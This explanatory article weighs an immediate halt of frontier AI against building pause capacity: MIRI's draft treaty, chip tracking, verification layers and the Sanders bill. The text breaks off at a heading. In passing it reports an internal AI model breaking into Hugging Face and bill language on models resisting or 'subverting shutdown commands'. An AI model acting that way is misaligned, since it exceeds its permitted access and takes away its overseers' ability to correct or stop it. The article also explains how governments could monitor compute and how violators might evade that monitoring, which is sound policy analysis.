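# Halting AI now or building the means to halt it after a warning

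## What is the choice between halting now and preparing to halt later?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems, and each generation can do more than the one before. Some researchers and some of the companies' leaders fear that a later generation will cause a catastrophe. People might lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or somebody might use one to make a biological weapon. Some people who share this fear want development to stop now, while others want governments to build the means of stopping it and use them if a warning comes.

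The disagreement goes back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, signed by thousands, asking AI companies to pause for six months. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that when a group of people worried about AI debated the idea later that year, the organisers could find nobody to defend an immediate six-month pause. Some participants preferred a "surgical" pause, in which the leading developers would stop only just before AI became dangerous. Researchers learn more about controlling AI when they have advanced models to experiment on, and a country that pauses early gives its rivals time to catch up. But nobody may know when the right moment for a surgical pause has come.

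### The terms

A halt is a stop of any length to the development of more capable AI, and a pause is a halt that is meant to end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) takes up an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a company stops improving its frontier systems for a time and spends all its computing power on serving customers. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The same group's list includes a rule that would put a nine-month lag on the models a company uses for its own AI research.

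Pause capacity is the technical, legal and institutional means to carry out and verify a halt once somebody has decided on one. A reliable record of where the world's AI chips are would be one part of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, calls global pause capacity an "off switch". The name is misleading, because it can be taken to mean a button for turning off one AI system. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, also had to explain to a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off switch would not itself shut anything down (testimony on openparliament.ca).

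A warning shot is an alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could move governments to act. A possible recent example came in July 2026, when an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the news should change people's view of the risk. A trigger is a condition that governments agree beforehand will set off a halt once someone finds that it has been met. One possible trigger is a test result showing that a model can carry out AI research without human help.

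Lead time is how long it takes to build pause capacity and get it ready for use. For example, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, sophisticated checks built into chips would take "a few years" to develop and install on enough of the world's hardware.

### The argument that there is no fire alarm

A plan to halt AI after a warning assumes that people will recognise the warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, challenged that assumption in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do.

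Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire as smoke began to fill the room. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Each person was glancing at the others for a sign of alarm while trying to look calm.

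A fire alarm ends this standoff by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish walking out. Yudkowsky points out that the alarm does this even though it isn't very good evidence of fire, and smoke under a door is better evidence.

He claims that AI will give warning signs but no clear alarm before AGI is running. Part of his evidence is historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. If the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge it this badly, people further away will misjudge it more.

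Yudkowsky also argues that any sign of progress can be explained away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier than they had thought. Sceptics could say the same about the board game Go after DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered it. Prominent researchers named signs that would convince them, such as seeing for themselves how to build AGI with current tools, but those signs would come too late to be of much use as a warning.

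He also argues, in what he calls the law of continued failure, that a society that mishandles a large and foreseeable problem will probably mishandle the next jolt too, because a society able to respond well would have started earlier.

The essay is about technical research on making AI safe, which Yudkowsky wanted people to begin immediately. It doesn't propose a halt, but its reasoning extends to one fairly easily. If no event will ever make it common knowledge that the time to act has come, a plan to halt "when the time comes" is likely to lead to a late halt or none.

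Nine years on, Yudkowsky's predictions have a mixed record. He imagined that sceptics near the end would still insist that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and experts still disagree about how close the danger is, much as he expected. But the fear of looking foolish has weakened a good deal, even though no single alarm has rung. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters that there was a "need to pace" AI as models become more capable (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

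*Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck* (2021), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, argues that worrying about a risk can become acceptable gradually. Climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons all drew a lot of caution, though there seems to have been no single moment when worrying about them became acceptable. Grace also suggested that people could deliberately build fire alarms, and an agreed trigger for a halt is roughly that. Her examples weaken the claim that people act only after an alarm. But concern about climate change built up over decades, and AI may not allow that much time.

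### If a clear warning does come

Yudkowsky no longer bases his case on the claim that there will be no warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares answer "Maybe". They expect any warning shot to be ambiguous and to come from a fairly weak AI, since a strong one would leave no one the chance to respond. They also think a warning would help only people who had prepared for it.

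Suppose instead that the warning is clear and governments believe it. They would still have to organise a halt in time. The fire-alarm argument doesn't address whether they could, because it concerns whether people will decide to act, and in this case they already have.

*Stop AI Now*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, expects the process of halting AI to be slow. The United States would have to decide to stop, reach an agreement with China and perhaps a few other countries, and then bring in the rest of the world. *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, a post from mid-2026, also says that nobody can pause "on a dime" and that AI would keep advancing while governments tried to stop it. One commenter under the post disagreed, writing that a frightened American government could simply order the big domestic companies to stop, which would get it perhaps 80 percent of the way, and settle the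 details afterwards.

These two views are about different halts. An order to a few American companies might well be quick, but it would last only while the United States stayed ahead of its rivals. *Stop AI Now* estimates that lead at a few months or, with luck, a few years. A longer halt needs other countries to join and a system for each to check on the others, and that system takes time to build.

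The opportunity to build the means to halt AI may also disappear without notice. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and finds no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a new model what it will be able to do. So even a government that trusts itself to recognise a dangerous AI system could miss the date after which it can no longer stop one. Some people go further and argue that if the means take longer to build than any warning would allow, the case for halting early still holds even if the warnings are good.

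### Four positions

Some people would halt AI development now. *Stop AI Now* compares it to a runaway train with fraying brakes, heading for a cliff that nobody can see. MIRI has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. A 2025 statement with over 50,000 signatures, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that development would be safe, and strong public support for it.

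Others would build the capacity to pause AI but halt it only in response to a trigger. Barnett writes for governments in this position, which may see no justification for restrictions today but want to keep the option. The AI company employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier statement in July 2026 take a similar position. Fortune (2026) reported that they want tools for slowing AI but are not asking anyone to slow down yet.

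People who already think a halt is necessary may also want the same tools as a first step toward it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on the subject argues that a global halt is the only sufficient response to the present situation, but proposes starting with the off switch as a fallback if a halt is not yet politically feasible.

The last group would do neither. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would push AI work towards countries and researchers who care less about safety, and slow safety research too. A newer objection is that the opportunity has passed. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a 2026 commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, claims that geopolitics is dismantling even the modest version of the idea, a slowdown of the most capable systems based on agreed thresholds.

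People who would halt on a trigger and people who regard the off switch as a first step want governments to build the same things. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI hopes the off switch will win "broader near-term support than a full ban". Advocates of an immediate halt also need most of this machinery if the halt is to last. These groups would disagree about the trigger, because people who think a halt is already overdue will want a condition that is easy to meet.

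The three groups disagree about whether AI development should continue while the means to halt it are being built. Those who would let it continue expect to benefit from the AI developed in the meantime, including better models for safety research. Some also worry that the public would turn against later pauses if an early one were followed by no visible danger.

### Why chips are the point of control

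Nearly every plan for stopping AI relies on controlling the specialised chips that supply its computing power, or compute. Chips are physical objects that a government can find, count and keep from crossing a border. Algorithms, data and finished models are much harder to control because they are information. Barnett puts the largest openly available models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

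*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the argument in detail. Training a large model is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Governments can deny chips to particular users and measure how much computing power a set of chips provides. A few firms dominate chip design, chip manufacturing, and the production of the lithography machines that print the circuits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board repeats these points and adds that frontier AI requires compute, since the amount developers use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. By its figures, a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so an inspector tracking new chips would have few factories to watch.

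Controlling AI through chips works much better before a dangerous model exists than after. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. Inspectors who started after the model was trained would have to watch very small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting the model would not remove that need, because nobody has yet found a way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

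## What would halting AI now involve?

People who want to halt AI now disagree about what should stop. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. Sanders's office called this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026), though companies could still train better models in the data centres they already have. A bipartisan bill would act on finished models instead. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to throttle or shut down a model that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026). Such an order would not by itself stop the company from training the next model.

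*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats training and inference (running a finished model) as separate targets for restriction. A government might need to restrict inference to prevent misuse, or to stop AI systems from doing AI research on their own. It might also need to restrict research on algorithms, since better algorithms let developers get more out of the same chips.

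Proposals also differ about who stops. OpenAI has pledged to pause its own development if it reaches the "critical" level in its safety policy, until it can build better controls. Fortune reported in July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed that threshold, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. In August Sanders wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about such promises, as Axios reported in *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as quoted by Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). A company could keep that promise by finishing a dangerous model and not releasing it. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that if one developer's model fails a safety test, other developers also pause related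 work.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If they failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland set this out in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a halt infeasible and undesirable.

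That pause could end within months. Other people would wait until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades, or would never allow anyone to build it.

The difference between a halt and pacing is partly one of degree. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of its compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable. A cap of zero would be a halt. In their example, the share falls from 64 percent to 19 percent, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

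### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a detailed plan for a worldwide halt, with fifteen draft articles and a commentary on each. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published it in November 2025. They want to stop AI from becoming more capable while letting people keep using the AI they already have.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed and could later admit other countries. A technical body under the council would handle the details, and in an emergency its director could immediately tighten the limits for up to thirty days.

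Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. So they want nearly every country to join. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, could declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

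The limits on training depend on how much arithmetic a computer does to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

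These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the maximum, to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had passed the maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP. Their owners could keep running them but could not improve them much, because of the separate limit on further training.

Scher and colleagues would rather base limits on what a model can do, but nobody can know that before training. They chose a low numerical limit because nobody knows at what point models become dangerous.

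A developer who wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show the technical body all the code and data beforehand. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

#### Finding the chips

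These rules work only if governments know where the chips are. Countries would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

The 16-chip figure is consistent with the limits on training. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in low-precision arithmetic at half their top speed. At that rate, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴.

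Each country would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find its larger clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely.

The deadline looks realistic for large data centres but doubtful for small clusters. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres in days or weeks. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and say anything below 100 may be quite difficult. They also think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hidden cluster of 100 of these chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. With today's algorithms, that would produce a model well behind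 the frontier, so missing a few small clusters would not immediately undermine the treaty.

Chip factories could keep operating as long as inspectors could track each new chip to a declared data centre. The council could also limit how many chips the factories made each year.

#### Limits on research

Hidden clusters become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After eight years at that rate, a model that now takes 100,000 chips to train would take about 15, which is too few for the treaty to cover.

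They would therefore also ban research on ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training over many small sites, and designs for better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and put auditors in some organisations.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also describes the researchers' skills as rare but warns that they may spread as more people enter the field. A few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be hard to catch in any case.

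In the United States, a ban might also conflict with freedom of speech. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued a publication that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, which might have led to a Supreme Court ruling on that principle.

#### Enforcement

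Inspectors at the data centres would check that chips were running permitted models and not training new ones. If the inspectors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Barnett describes this as a last resort for governments that don't trust any subtler form of monitoring, and points out that they would lose the economic benefits of running AI.

A country that broke the rules would first face measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, other countries could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A country could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters when it left.

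A country must open a suspected site to a surprise inspection within 24 hours of the council's demand, but the council can make that demand only by consensus. The United States and China both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and, in the end, on the threat of force, which a single country could use without the council's prior approval.

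#### What would stop on the first day

On the day the treaty took effect, governments could order every data centre they already knew about to stop large training runs, and they could stop funding the banned research. But nobody could approve a medium-sized training run until the inspectors, the technical body and the list of approved techniques were in place. Until then, developers who obeyed the law could not carry out medium-sized runs that the treaty would permit, and anyone with hidden chips would face weaker enforcement than the treaty provides for.

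Reaching that first day would also take time. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement "is not going to be implemented tomorrow" and outline one possible six-stage route. The United States and China start with joint declarations, then exchange information about their data centres, then test ways of checking on each other. The ban on large training runs takes effect only in the fourth stage. Lifland's pause could come much sooner because it could begin without China.

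#### The costs

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would forgo benefits from more capable AI and give up the American lead. It would hurt industry and financial markets, and inspections might expose secrets. They acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers, but think superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. They also call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea".

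The draft treaty also accepts a risk by letting chips survive. A country that broke the treaty could use its existing data centres to build superintelligence quickly, before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but the draft keeps them because people get so much use out of existing AI.

Whether a halt is worth these sacrifices depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the treaty. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or thinks a few years of careful work would solve the problem, could reasonably refuse a halt that might last decades.

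### Krueger's plan to change the chips

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" but would enforce it differently. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) summarises a plan for a "hardwired" pause from a paper by a large team of researchers. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. A thief or smuggler could not use one to train a new model.

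Governments could quickly stop the production of training chips if they agreed to, because it depends on TSMC and only a few other companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that three companies make the special memory that AI chips need and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. PauseAI, a campaign group, says that ASML's machines have remote kill switches and concludes that in some ways "the Pause button is already built". But using those switches would do a lot of other damage, because the same factories make chips for smartphones.

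If chip production stopped, the number of chips would stop growing, but every chip already in a data centre could still train models. To halt training on the first day, governments would also have to order companies to stop, as under MIRI's draft, and then find and replace the existing chips.

Krueger's team thinks governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of those chips, but they might still miss up to a thousand in every million. The missed chips would matter little if they were scattered among many owners, but a thousand H100s in one secret facility could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. Krueger says the plan would work without trusting China, but that depends on how good the search for existing chips is and whether outsiders can check China's part of it.

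Before the plan could work, somebody would also have to design inference-only chips and make enough of them to replace the current ones, and governments would have to set up an authority to decide which models to approve. MIRI's draft mentions a cruder method that could start earlier, which is to connect existing chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so these chips could still run models but couldn't train large ones. Inspectors would have to check that nobody put faster cables back in.

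A halt that used inference-only chips would still need limits on research. An approved model might be good enough at AI research to help people find better algorithms, which they could then test on any remaining training chips.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a third approach, through American law. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, and lawmakers unveiled it on 23 September (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

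The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models. According to the official summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

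A law like this could have a large effect on the first day. Only a few well-known American companies build frontier AI, and their executives would probably not risk prison. Congress wouldn't need a treaty or a register of chips to stop them. But companies in other countries could continue, and MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up.

The pause would last only until the regulator was ready, which could happen long before anyone knew how to make more capable AI safe. Companies could then resume work under the regulator's rules, as long as they stayed short of superintelligence.

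The regulator would then have to judge when a model was getting too close to superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would call that AGI. MIRI's draft uses "superintelligence" only for AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the bill's broader definition, a prosecutor might argue that some existing models are illegal, and the bill would have the regulator supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

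Krueger acknowledges that many people dismissed the bill as a messaging exercise, but he expects the Congress that meets in 2027 to take a pause seriously. Representative Yassamin Ansari has said a pause should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day one".

### Is "pause now" too vague to assess?

Critics of proposals to halt AI now object that nobody can weigh the drawbacks of a pause without knowing what would stop. They ask whether TSMC would have to close and whether there would still be new phones and laptops.

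MIRI's draft answers most questions of this kind. TSMC would stay open under inspection. People could keep using the existing versions of ChatGPT as long as inspectors could verify what the chips were doing. A university could train a small model for a week on 16 H100s without permission. A safety researcher could retrain an existing model with up to 10²³ FLOP, though anything above 10²² would need approval. The draft lacks some important details, including a precise definition of an AI chip and the exact line between permitted and prohibited research, and Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses. But it is specific enough for critics to argue that 10²⁴ FLOP is too low or that 120 days is too short.

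Krueger is clear about which chips factories would stop making and which they would make instead. The article is less clear about what would happen to training on existing chips before governments replaced them, and that largely determines how much would stop in the first year.

The objection is strongest against the temporary pause in the Sanders bill. The official summary does not define "advanced AI" or give a compute threshold, so a university or a small company could not tell from it whether to stop work. Sanders's office has also described the permanent ban in two ways. In the September announcement, the ban covers systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", while in the summary, the regulator supervises the removal of such abilities. It is therefore unclear whether a company that found its model resisting shutdown could repair it or would have to delete it.

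Congress could specify who has to stop by writing a compute threshold into the bill. It would then have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, or restrict research on algorithms, as MIRI proposes.

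## What would the means to stop AI later consist of?

A government that wants to be able to halt AI later has to know where the AI chips are, including any that their owners have hidden. It also needs ways to check what the chips are running and limit what they can run, and the legal authority to order a stop. Some of these capabilities already exist in part, mainly because the United States has spent several years trying to keep advanced chips out of China.

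*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of MIRI, lists 35 measures and grades how ready the technology for each was in July 2025. A high grade means no technical obstacle remained, a medium grade means real-world use would have taken significant effort, and a low grade means no working prototype existed.

| Task | High | Medium | Low |
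|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Shipment records, periodic inspections, permanent monitoring of data centres | Moving chips into declared data centres | Location checks built into chips |
| Controlling chip production | Watching for new factories, shutting factories verifiably | Restricting equipment, inspecting factories | Confirming that new chips contain the agreed controls |
| Controlling the use of chips | Compute limits, controls on whole data centres | Capability limits, deciding which data centres to monitor, inference-only chips | Controls in hardware, controls in software, limits on consumer computers |
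| Overseeing developers | Mandatory reporting, outside testing, espionage, whistleblowers | Safety inspections, resident auditors | Automated auditors |
| Keeping models from spreading | Controlled access, limits on open release | Securing models and algorithmic secrets | Models tied to particular hardware, models that nobody can retrain |
| Restricting research | Tracking researchers, instructing AI models not to help | Defining and banning dangerous research, monitoring researchers' work | None |

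A measure can get a high grade without being in place. No technical obstacle prevents American and Chinese inspectors from visiting each other's data centres, but the two governments have no agreement to allow it. Both ways of controlling a chip from the inside, through its hardware or its software, get low grades. Until those work, governments would have to act on whole data centres, for example by cutting the power or slowing the connections between chips.

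### Counting and locating chips

The simplest way to track chips is to start at the factory. The manufacturer records who bought each chip, the buyer reports where it is, and an inspector visits from time to time to check that it is still there. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis also propose that governments review the records of chips already sold.

Inspections can fail if the owner doesn't cooperate. In June 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, stopped selling to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, after inspecting its data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed's staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang believed Megaspeed had not sent chips to China, but acknowledged that others were smuggling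 in computers with Nvidia chips. He said Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to smugglers.

Huang also told the senators about Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets Nvidia's customers show government auditors which chips they have and where they are. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that this is a change from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. But by MIRI's estimate, smugglers may have taken more chips into China than the tool covers.

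#### Measuring distance by signal delay

Fleet Intelligence collects internet addresses and time stamps, according to Parameter, an investment site. An owner can disguise an internet address, but the time a signal takes to travel is harder to fake because nothing moves faster than light.

To measure it, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Since the number is random, the owner can't prepare a reply beforehand, and the signature shows which chip sent it.

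Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. The signal has to go out and back, so the chip can be no further away than

maximum distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner claims the chip is in a data centre nearby. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, or at least 17 by radio, which travels at the full speed of light.

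A busy network or a slow processor can delay a chip's reply, but the reply can never arrive faster than the signal can travel. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server that contacted it, but a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away. Governments would need landmark servers close to the data centres, and even then they would have trouble telling which side of a border a chip was on.

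A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The server then gets no reply, and somebody has to go and look for the chip. A location check also wouldn't catch a Chinese developer who rents chips in another country over the internet, since those chips are where they should be. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, complained at the hearing about reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

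Szkutak (2025), in *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl*, reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from signal delay. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis's low grade for location checks is therefore partly out of date. But they meant secure features in the chip itself, which would have to work even when the owner wanted to cheat.

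#### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for these chips.

The mechanism would not have to use signal delay, because the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists timed replies through a landmark server as one option, alongside periodic audits and certificates from American companies that control the chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the audits need only be "periodic". Unless inspectors come at random or at very short notice, an owner can move the evidence before they arrive.

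The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act and a physicist who has designed chips, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

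In July, Senate negotiators planned to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and on 3 December he agreed to attach three chip bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, but congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

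Even if the act becomes law, it will cover only exported chips. A government preparing for a halt would also need to track the chips in American data centres, where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their training.

### Finding undeclared data centres

A government can estimate how many chips are missing by comparing the number factories have made with the number on its register. The difference includes broken chips and bookkeeping errors as well as hidden chips, so inspectors still have to look for undeclared data centres.

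Large data centres are easier to find because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and its cooling can roughly double that. At that rate, 10,000 chips need about 14 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes. A cluster of 100 chips needs about 140 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket. This helps explain why MIRI expects small clusters to be much harder to find.

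Satellite images can show construction, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what is inside a building. Intelligence agencies can supplement them with intercepted messages, purchase records and informants. These methods all exist today, but there is no international register of AI chips to check the results against.

Inspectors would also have to look for secret chip factories, since chips made there would never appear in the records. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis think the technology for this is ready, and that governments could use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a known factory had shut. If countries agreed only to stop making AI chips, they could check on one another without entering a data centre.

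### Checking what declared data centres run

An inspector who has found a data centre still has to work out what it is doing, and the owner will not want to hand over its code and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how rival governments could check this without exposing secrets. Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer trained its models as it reported, and that the models, data and code meet the agreed rules. They would also have to confirm that the reports cover everything the known data centres did, and that nobody has hidden other large collections of chips.

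Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully built, should be able to establish on its own everything that needs to be verified, so the system could still work if one layer failed.

The first layer uses security features inside the chips. A chip with "secure boot" starts up only with software that carries an approved signature. A chip with "confidential computing" protects data while processing it and can prove to an outsider which software it is running. Chips with these features could keep records of their activity for inspectors to analyse. Some versions of these features are already common, and Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia's location software uses confidential computing. But companies bought these features to keep out thieves and hackers. For a treaty, the features would have to withstand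 a government that owns the chips and can take apart as many as it likes.

The second layer is a set of network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. Both sides would examine the taps before installing them. Software would then compare the copied data with the work the operator declared.

The third layer uses sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre has done. If inspectors estimate 100 units of work in a month and the operator reports 70, the operator would need to explain the other 30. Inspectors would also rerun samples of the reported work on a small cluster that both sides trusted, to check that the results matched. An operator might still hide a forbidden job by claiming that its permitted work was unusually inefficient. To catch that, inspectors would need a reliable estimate of how much power each kind of job should use, which Baker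 and colleagues list as an open research problem.

The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. They need little new technology and have precedents in other fields. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues concluded that governments could get some assurance from these three personnel-based layers with little preparation. They expected a determined government could get around the chip features, taps and sensors unless researchers first made substantial progress. Governments that had to halt AI in late 2026 would therefore depend mostly on the personnel-based layers and on crude measures such as turning chips off.

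### Limiting use through hardware

Cutting a data centre's power or slowing its data connections requires someone to go to the site or trust the owner to do it. A hardware-enabled mechanism would limit what a chip could do, wherever it was.

#### Operating licences

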